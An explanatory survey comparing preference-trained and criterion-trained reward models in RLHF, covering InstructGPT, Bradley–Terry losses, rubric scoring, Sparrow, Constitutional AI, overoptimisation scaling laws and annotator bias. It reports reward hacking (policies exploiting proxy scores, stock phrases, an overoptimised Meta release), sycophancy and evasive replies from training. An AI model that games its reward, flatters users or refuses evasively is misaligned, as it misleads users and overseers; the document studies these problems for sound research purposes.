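# Choosing between preference-trained and criterion-trained reward models in RLHF

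## How reward models are trained from preferences and from written criteria

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on tasks where no program can check the answer, such as summarising an article or advising a patient. People, or other language models in their place, judge sample answers. Developers use these judgements to build a reward model, a function that gives any new answer a score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the language model being trained, usually called the policy, so that its answers get higher scores.

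Developers obtain a reward score in two main ways. A preference-trained reward model learns from pairs of answers in which the preferred answer is labeled. A criterion-trained reward model scores an answer against explicit statements of what it should do or avoid, such as "no disallowed content" or "no unneeded text". Some systems combine the two.

### From a pretrained model to a trained policy

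*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the form of the pipeline that most later work starts from. It describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers (supervised fine-tuning). The contractors then ranked four to nine sampled answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters to predict the rankings. The last step was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The policy wrote an answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring answers more likely.

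This last step maximises the following quantity, where E stands for an average:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer written by the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the fraction compares how likely π and π₀ are to write y. The logarithm of that fraction, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. If the policy has become eight times as likely as π₀ to give a certain answer, the logarithm is about 2.08, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.21 from its reward. The shift increases the total reward only if the score has risen by more than that. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, which is training past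 the point where a higher score still means a better answer.

In the last term, z is text from the original pretraining data and γ is its weight. The team included this term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's results on some public language benchmarks. Many later versions of the objective omit it. Any scoring function can replace r. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the same KL-penalised objective with a score from written criteria in its place.

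### Learning a score from comparisons

A comparison shows which answer somebody preferred but not by how much, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer on its own. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. It gives every answer a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

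where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). Take two answers with scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82, and the model predicts that people will prefer the first answer 82% of the time. Scores of 7.0 and 5.5 give the same 82%.

To build such a model, developers usually take a copy of a language model and put a single linear layer at its end, so that it outputs one number in place of a next word, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe. Training then minimises a loss over all labelled pairs, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the other:

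loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

In the example above, the loss is 0.20 if people chose the answer with the higher score and 1.70 if they chose the other one, so training changes the scores most when the model is confidently wrong.

The loss for a preference-trained reward model depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. A score of 3 from such a model has no meaning in isolation, and anyone who adds a second reward to it has to account for this.

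The labels are also quite noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other in about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of labellers who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for a group of labellers whose data was not used in training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, still uses pairwise labels but omits the separate reward model. It applies the same Bradley–Terry loss to the policy, with β log(π/π₀) as an implicit score.

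### Three ways to turn criteria into a score

A list of criteria is commonly called a rubric, a term from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade an answer on several scales, from atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question.

A reward model can also be trained analytically, by regression on ratings of separate attributes. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, annotators rated each answer on its own, using five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A model can learn to predict these ratings directly, without comparing answers. Someone then has to choose weights to combine the five predicted ratings into a reward, and a higher rating is not always better. The judging instructions in *Self-Evaluation Is Already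 There* (2026), which uses the same five attributes, describe complexity and verbosity as properties to record, not maximise. The data help more with some weights than with others. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), correctness correlated with overall helpfulness at 0.94, coherence at 0.50 and verbosity at only 0.06.

A weighted rule set scores an answer on yes-or-no propositions, such as whether the answer includes a statement that the model cannot comply. A language model judges each proposition, and the reward is a weighted sum of the judgments. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) is the best-known example.

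The third form gives every prompt its own rubric and leaves the checking to a grader, a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, with a reference answer as a guide, and computed the reward as a normalised weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

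Each cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for "pitfalls" (common or dangerous errors). Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. If the only criterion is "the final answer is correct", the formula gives the pass-or-fail reward that developers use for mathematics and code.

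Negative criteria complicate the sum. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, allows between −10 and +10 points per criterion and divides by the positive points only. Here is an invented rubric in that style, for a person who asks about chest pain that spreads to the arm, with the verdicts on one answer:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
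| Tells the person to call emergency services now | +10 | yes | +10 |
| Explains what to do while waiting | +5 | no | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | yes | +3 |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −6 | yes | −6 |

The answer earns 7 of 18 possible points, a score of 0.39. Without the overconfident diagnosis, it would earn 13 points, or 0.72.

Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase a pitfall positively ("avoids stating a diagnosis as certain"), so its weight is always in the denominator and is added to the numerator only when the answer avoids the error. On the same four criteria, the flawed answer then scores 13/24, or 0.54, and the corrected one 19/24, or 0.79. The mistake lowers the score less under this method, and a blank answer scores 0.25 because it commits no errors.

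Scoring methods differ in how they treat negative scores. An answer to the chest-pain question that contains only the false certainty scores −6/18. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the scoring as raising any negative score to 0, and *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarise clinical evidence, does the same. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) keeps negative scores for single conversations and clips only the average. The difference may be small on a benchmark, but in a training reward it determines whether a harmful answer ranks below an empty one or level with it.

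Developers can also have the grader read the whole rubric and return one rating from 1 to 10, instead of calculating a score from separate criteria. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with this variant, but the rating doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

### Two questions inside "preference or criterion"

The contrast between preferences and criteria combines two separate questions. The first is whether the labels record a choice between answers or a judgement on a stated criterion. The second is whether developers use criteria to score the policy's answers directly, or to produce comparisons and then train on those. Two systems from 2022 show why the distinction matters.

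*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind. The researchers wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and collected two kinds of label. In one task, raters picked the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference model. In the other, raters tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule, then recorded whether it had. These judgements trained a rule model, which estimates the probability that a given dialogue breaks a given rule.

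During reinforcement learning the team added the preference score to the average rule score, so Sparrow's written criteria acted directly on the policy. Because the two scores had different ranges, the team first rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation. It also added small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. When the team trained on the preference score alone, raters liked the replies much better than those of the untrained baseline, but the model broke more rules. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did adding hostile conversations to the training prompts, and the two together gave the lowest rate. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

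In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used written criteria to produce training data. They wrote two sets of 16 principles about harmlessness, one for each of two training stages. In the supervised stage, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The team then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, a language model read a prompt, two answers and one principle, and chose the better answer. The label was the probability it gave to each option, which preserved how close the choice was and worked much better than forcing every label to 0 or 1. The team combined about 183,000 of these machine comparisons about harmlessness with 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness to train an ordinary preference model, which was the only model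 used to score the policy's answers.

Constitutional AI takes its standard of harmlessness from written criteria but gets its reward from a model trained on preferences. Another way to combine criteria and preferences is to score responses against a checklist, turn the scores into preference pairs, and train on the pairs with DPO.

| Method | What a label records | What then trains the policy |
|---|---|---|
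| InstructGPT | a person's ranking of several answers | a preference-trained model's score |
| Constitutional AI, harmlessness part | a language model's choice between two answers under a written principle | a preference-trained model's score |
| Sparrow's rule model | a person's verdict on whether a dialogue broke a rule | the rule model's score, added to a preference score |
| Rubrics as Rewards | a grader's verdict on each criterion | the weighted sum of the verdicts |
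| Checklist feedback with DPO | a grader's verdict on each checklist item | pairs that developers form from the checklist scores |

When a grader scores answers directly against the criteria, a developer can look up which criterion lost an answer points, but the grader has to run throughout training. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt, which at 7 to 20 criteria each means 112 to 320 checks per prompt. Converting the criteria into comparisons moves that work to the start, but leaves a single score that nobody can break down by criterion.

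### Overoptimisation and how to measure it

Bai and colleagues noticed that too much training made their models worse. The policy became harsh in its replies to harmful prompts, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of them. Training maximises a score that is only a proxy for quality, and past some point the score rises without quality improving, which is called reward hacking.

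Measuring overoptimization with human judges is expensive, because it takes fresh judgements at many stages of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced what has become the standard alternative. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on 90% of these labels, and the rest were kept for testing. The team then optimised against a proxy and used the gold model to score the answers at each stage.

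The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the KL penalty coefficient in the training objective). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons delayed or softened the fall, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the curve without raising the curve, much as ending the run sooner would have done, though Gao and colleagues warn that this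 result may depend on their settings.

The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors grow as the answers move away from the training data. If the proxy were just the gold score plus independent random noise of the same variance (and both followed a bell curve), each extra proxy point would still correspond to half a gold point on average, so the gold score would keep rising. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of a growing error. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping.

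*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reran earlier experiments with larger models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised the number of comparisons M from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gold score grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% over this five-hundredfold increase in data. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The study selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Omitting the reward model does not avoid overoptimization either, since *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and its relatives.

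Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the design measures only the distance between the proxy and the labels, so it cannot detect errors in the labels themselves. Real labels can miss what people want, for example when an answer only looks right to the person judging it. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, count the belief that a higher reward means better behaviour among the assumptions that RLHF inherited from older fields, where engineers could define success exactly.

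A labeller who compares two replies makes every trade-off between their qualities at once, following instructions that can't be read from the finished reward model. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, then to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the final models. Anthropic's earlier raters had chosen the more harmless reply, and Bai and colleagues suspect that this taught the preference model to reward evasive replies. With written criteria, the list and its weights set these trade-offs and anyone can read them, but any quality left off the list has a weight of zero.

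## The case for preference-trained reward models

Comparisons can capture qualities that nobody thought to list. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their dog has died, and it drafts two replies, both kind, accurate and equally long. Most readers would quickly prefer one, perhaps because the other turns to practical advice a sentence too soon, but many would struggle to explain why. A preference-trained reward model needs only their choice. Supporters argue that the model's score therefore reflects coherence, tone and judgement in roughly the proportions in which people weigh them, while a rubric includes only what its writer could put into words. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) start from the view that simple rules often cannot capture complex human preferences.

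Comparisons also have a practical advantage, because annotators don't need to share a rating scale. A rating of 3 out of 5 is useful only if all annotators use the scale in the same way. Liu and colleagues combined labels from people and several language models, and saw no practical way to hold them all to one standard. They therefore chose comparisons, even though scoring answers one at a time had worked better in other studies.

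### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Rating datasets and preference datasets usually contain different answers, which makes them hard to compare. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and preferences for the same answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators per prompt rated two answers on the five HelpSteer scales. They then chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down their reasons. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie. The team averaged the three closest judgements for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

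The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with the strength of the preference between them. But when both answers had the same rating, annotators still shared a preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons recorded differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to show.

The raw comparisons were not especially reliable. Agreement between annotators' preferences was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering raised this to 0.88, above the 0.79 for helpfulness ratings, but partly by discarding the difficult pairs.

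Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested these models on RewardBench, a benchmark by Lambert and colleagues that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

| Training signal | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
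| Preferences, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
| Written reasons, followed by the choice | 88.1 |
| The choice alone, in the same format | 90.0 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

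An older variant subtracts m from the score difference inside σ, so it pushes the model to separate the two answers by at least m points. If a "much better" answer leads by 1.5 points, the standard loss is 0.20, the weighted loss is 0.60 and the older variant's is 1.70. The older variant scored 91.5, no better than the standard loss.

Once the loss used the strength of each preference, ratings and preferences performed about equally well. Training on ratings first and preferences second did best, and extrapolating from the first model's weights to the second's raised the score further, to 94.1. These gains are small, and the comparison tests the format of the label more than the use of criteria, because a helpfulness rating is itself an overall judgement. The model trained on five attribute ratings is the closest to a criterion-trained reward model, and it scored only 0.3 points below the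 best model trained on preferences alone.

The models in the last two rows of the table read both answers together and write a verdict. Training them to write the annotators' reasons first made them less accurate than training them on the choice alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out implicitly why one answer is better, and that this is more effective than imitating people's explanations. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument from tacit judgement, that people can recognise quality without explaining it. But it comes from about 6,600 prompts with free-form reasons, and the team warns that more structured explanations might change the result.

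### Votes and live users

A reward model's accuracy matters only if the policy trained on it improves. Frick, Li and colleagues tested this with human votes in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had nine reward models pick preferred answers. They then used DPO to train one copy of the policy on each reward model's choices, and put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a public website, where visitors cast 12,190 votes, each between two anonymous answers.

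The untuned policy scored 1178 on the Arena's scale. Five of the nine reward models produced better policies, scoring 1189 to 1216, and the other four produced policies scoring 1172 to 1176, no better than the untuned one. The best policy's 38-point lead corresponds to winning about 55% of votes against the untuned policy. Two of the reward models, ArmoRM and Nemotron-4-340B, were trained on ratings, and their policies came fifth, at 1189, and last, at 1172. The other seven models' policies scored 1173 to 1216, so the kind of label does not by itself explain the results.

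The experiment also casts doubt on RewardBench scores. The accompanying paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports a negative correlation among top models between RewardBench scores and the quality of the trained policy. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, scored 93.8 on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it finished slightly below the untuned one. Accuracy on real human votes was a better predictor, particularly in a reward model's weakest categories, where the correlation reached 0.80. Frick and colleagues think the weakest categories matter because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. All of these correlations are rough because the experiment included only nine reward models.

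*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted the conversations to be engaging, a quality that is hard to break down into criteria. Annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained two reward models on the rankings. A pointwise Bradley–Terry model, which scores each reply separately, guided reinforcement learning. To check whether each new version beat the last, the team used both this model and a pairwise model, which reads two replies together and picks one. They added the pairwise model to catch policies that had learned to exploit the pointwise score.

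After launch, Meta tested eight new versions on randomly chosen groups of users for a week each. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth (how regularly people engaged at all) and up to 19.4% in depth (how much engaged users did).

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model for user conversations preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high, but one for internal test conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time. Among live users, breadth was flat and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had overoptimised, and now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. The disagreement that exposed the problem was between reward signals from different sources of conversations, not between the pointwise and pairwise designs.

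CharacterFlywheel shows that preference training can sustain a long series of improvements, but it does not compare preferences with criteria. The versions also differed in their data and features, including image generation. Meta's goal is engagement, which may differ from what is good for users. Meta also monitored explicit measures, such as false refusals, preachy tone and repeated phrases, rather than relying on preferences alone.

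### More comparisons, if they are good ones

Liu and colleagues provide the main evidence that preference training scales. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million after checking, and trained eight reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The advantage carried over to policy training, measured by average score on four chat benchmarks. A policy that scored 33.2 after supervised fine-tuning scored 40.9 after training with the new reward model, compared with 34.4 and 31.6 with two older Skywork reward models.

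Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the team's small starting set brought no improvement. In a separate test, filtering with language models without human guidance added 0.1 points, while human checking added 2.3. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs. Language models labelled others, using human-checked examples as a guide, and reward models filtered the rest.

The reward model's improvement also depended on how annotators made their comparisons. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved it by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also saw a list of desired qualities and a guideline for that prompt, and 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol, with search engines and other tools. The result favours comparisons as a format for labels, but it complicates the case for unexplained judgement, since the most useful preferences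 came from people who had written criteria in front of them.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with 1,865 mostly new prompts, most of which have one right answer among four. The same Skywork model led the published ranking with 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising answers that stay on topic, but its weakest result was 66.3% at checking exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a few lines of code can verify.

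The benchmark predicted the results of best-of-16 sampling much better than those of PPO training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results. When Malik and colleagues used 17 of the models to train policies with PPO, reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, provided they suited the policy. This suggests that beyond a moderate level, a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy.

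### Annotators' habits and tastes

Preference labels also reflect annotator tendencies that developers do not want a reward model to learn. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%, perhaps partly because of the order. A baseline using only length matched 59.8% of the Arena votes on hard prompts, not far behind the best trained reward model's 66.6%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that strain during long labelling sessions changes what annotators reward.

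Supporters reply that much of the disagreement between annotators is noise, which averages out, and there is good evidence for this. Aouad and colleagues simulated noisy choices that reversed 33.6% of their 300,000 labels. Reward quality still improved at about the expected rate as comparisons were added, though they suspect that noisy labels require more data. In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, three people labeled each pair. A pointwise model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was as accurate as one trained only on unanimous pairs (71.0% and 70.9% on pairs where all three annotators agreed).

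Averaging does not remove a taste that most annotators share, because more labels only teach the reward model that taste more precisely. Developers can adjust the data to counter superficial habits, but only those that somebody has noticed. Meta, for example, removed pairs whose replies differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model could not rely on either.

### Do raters reward agreement?

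The most serious shared taste may be people's liking for answers that agree with them. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or endorse their views regardless of merit, led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views, a result summarised in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because a choice between two answers leaves out most of what the annotator values but still records agreement, which is simpler, and further comparisons leave out the same information.

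*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. For example, if 30% of a model's answers to a question accept a false premise, but 45% of its highest-scoring answers do, training will make acceptance more common. If the share among the highest-scoring answers were 20%, training would make it rarer. Whether training increases sycophancy therefore depends on the labels and the starting model.

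Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the labels. They took three datasets of human preferences and used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. (On test sets with human labels, this grader matched people about 92% of the time.) For each dataset they calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

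| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | real users | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | annotators in five countries | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Raters favoured agreement overall, but weakly, and often where it was deserved. The worrying figure is the +23.4% preference for agreement among real users whose moral or interpersonal claims were wrong. Community Alignment, which sampled annotators to study differences in values, shows a slight preference for correction in the same situation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that comparisons inherently produce agreement bias. The bias seems to depend heavily on who makes the comparison and under what instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest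 rebalancing datasets so that agreement is not preferred where correction is needed. But they also point out that a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general from examples where agreement was deserved.

Written criteria can have the same problem. In the same study, the team had a language model turn values such as empathy and social harmony into grading rubrics, then used the rubrics to train a small model. After 1,000 steps, rubrics that emphasised a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than matching rubrics that suppressed it. The team had chosen these values because they were likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the result in both directions.

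### Reading and repairing the score

A preference-trained score has no fixed zero point, so a developer learns little from a single score. For example, Wang and colleagues' best model scored RewardBench answers between −33.5 and 2.7. If a preference-trained model overvalues something, the developer has no written criterion to delete.

Proponents usually reply that developers can repair the model with more examples. Meta's characters often answered Hindi speakers in English, partly because the reward model scored English replies higher. Nie and colleagues corrected this by collecting extra preference pairs and adding examples to the fine-tuning data, and failures fell from 75% to 1.5%. Someone first had to notice the fault, diagnose it and pay for new labels. Because the fine-tuning data also changed, it is hard to say how much the new preference pairs contributed.

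Another approach changes the reward model itself. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the final layer with a sum over many hidden factors, none of which can be negative:

r(x, y) = Σ θₖ(x, y) Φₖ

Here θₖ is how strongly factor k is present in an answer, and Φₖ is the weight of that factor across all answers. The model learns a probability distribution for each quantity instead of a fixed value, so it can represent uncertainty. The training objective pushes most factors towards zero. If an answer has factor strengths of 2.0, 0 and 1.5, and the weights are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, its reward is 1.6. The third factor might track formatting, and its zero weight keeps it from affecting the reward without anyone having to identify the bias in advance.

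The method clearly improved small reward models. With 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 68.8% to 74.2%, whereas an ensemble of ordinary reward models reached 69.9%. On a test where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.49 to 0.12. The method was also more robust to deliberately corrupted labels. It barely helped a reward model that was already strong, raising its RewardBench score only from 93.1 to 93.6.

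The evidence from policy training is weaker than it first appears. Duan and colleagues report that two policies improved on their starting models by averages of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight benchmarks, but the individual scores they list give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Two of the benchmarks account for most of the larger gain. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers and preferred the trained policy in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%. This shows that training helped, but it doesn't show whether training with an ordinary reward model would have helped as much. The factors are also harder to read than a rubric, and the team had to ask GPT-5 what the main ones meant.

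Other redesigns have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues compared several variants of one 27-billion-parameter reward model, including one that estimates its own uncertainty, and every variant with a modified loss scored lower on average than the plain version. They caution that this may not apply to other models. So far, better labels have produced larger and more consistent gains than modified loss functions.

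### Keeping the labels up to date

A reward model learns from answers that people have compared, but a policy in training soon writes different ones. The labels can become outdated quickly. At Meta, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was 72.5% accurate on that month's comparisons from fixed conversations, but only 56% to 58% accurate on batches from the next three months. On comparisons from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50–51%, about the same as guessing.

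Retraining on fresh labels solved most of this. Each new batch made the model accurate on that batch without reducing its accuracy on the old ones. By the end of December, it scored between 73.5% and 75.4% on all four batches of fixed conversations, and 63% to 67% on the live chats. Nie and colleagues credit their stable annotation guidelines, which kept old and new labels compatible. Recent prompts also helped. A policy trained on conversations with the latest version had 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on conversations with earlier versions.

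Using someone else's reward model carries a similar risk. Malik and colleagues found that policies did markedly worse when the reward model came from a different line of models or had learned from different kinds of prompts, even if it ranked near the top of their benchmark. They advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model and data. This makes preference training more expensive, because developers must train a reward model for each new family of policies and keep collecting comparisons as a policy changes.

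## The case for scoring against written criteria

Annotators can only reward what they notice, and in technical fields they may miss what matters most. One training prompt from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. An annotator without medical training could easily prefer a confident answer that works through the formula and recommends the full 780. The rubric has seven criteria, and a dose of about 150 is one of the two essential ones.

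With written criteria, a developer who knows what a deployment requires can state it instead of hoping that people's preferences reflect it. Shan and Shao count this control among the main reasons to use rubrics, along with interpretable scores. Criteria can also supplement automatic checks. In mathematics, for example, Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a test of the final answer would let through.

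### Reading the verdicts and editing the criteria

When a grader judges each criterion separately, a developer can trace a bad score to its cause. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives an example in which RIFL, an existing rubric-based reward model, compared two explanations of the difference between birding and bird watching. Most of its criteria concerned surface qualities such as conciseness, organisation and neutral tone. The inaccurate explanation received the higher total score, even though the grader had marked it as inaccurate. A developer can see from the separate verdicts that the rubric gave accuracy too little weight, whereas a preference-trained model that made the same mistake would have produced only a single score for each explanation.

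A developer can edit written criteria. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, a system from Alibaba in which an ordinary language model grades answers under written principles. The team never trains the grader. With the grader and the rest of the prompt unchanged, replacing the first draft of the principles with a refined version raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. For specialised domains, people compare the grader's choices with human labels, look for repeated mistakes, and add, delete or reword criteria. Experts approve each change. On a set of Chinese-language preferences, these domain criteria raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3%.

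Editing a criterion avoids the need for relabelling, whereas Meta had to collect new preference pairs to stop its characters answering Hindi speakers in English. However, somebody still has to notice the fault, and the policy still needs more training under the new reward. OpenRS also relied on preference labels to find its better principles. Another model proposed edits, and the team kept the versions that agreed best with about 2,000 human comparisons.

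### Are narrow questions easier to grade?

Checking whether an answer has three bullet points seems easier than judging whether it is good. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) worked out when this intuition holds by comparing a single pass-or-fail verdict on a whole answer with the average of K yes-or-no verdicts on separate requirements. Errors on separate requirements partly cancel out. If they are independent, the variance of the average is at most 1/(4K), or 0.025 for ten requirements, while the variance of a single verdict can reach 0.25. The benefit shrinks if the grader tends to make the same error on many requirements.

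Averaging also has a cost, because an answer that fails one requirement still earns credit for the others. Suppose that only an answer meeting every requirement is acceptable, so the ideal reward for a flawed answer is 0. If the grader errs on a fraction e of the items, and the answer really meets a fraction m of them, the expected squared error of the checklist reward is at most

(e + (1 − 2e) m)² + 1/(4K)

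A flawed answer should score 0, so the expected squared error of a single pass/fail verdict is the probability that it passes the answer. Suppose that probability is 30%, and that a grader using a ten-item checklist errs on 10% of items. For an answer that meets five items, the checklist's expected squared error is at most 0.275, slightly below the verdict's 0.30. For an answer that meets nine, the square of the checklist's expected score is already 0.67, so its error is more than twice the verdict's. A longer checklist doesn't fix this, because adding items reduces only the variance of the score.

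On the bicarbonate rubric, for example, an answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and mentions severe acidosis, but recommends the full 780 milliequivalents, would score 2.0 of 5.3 points, or 0.38, with Gunjal and colleagues' training weights. Partial credit is still useful early in training, when a strict reward would be 0 for almost every answer. Dash and colleagues used only a language model's checklist verdicts as the reward and raised results by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify.

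Gunjal and colleagues tested graders directly, using about 3,000 medical answers that clinicians had approved and a deliberately worse version of each. Graders of every size identified the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved most. However, the graders read the whole rubric and gave one rating, so the result is stronger evidence for using written criteria than for scoring each criterion separately.

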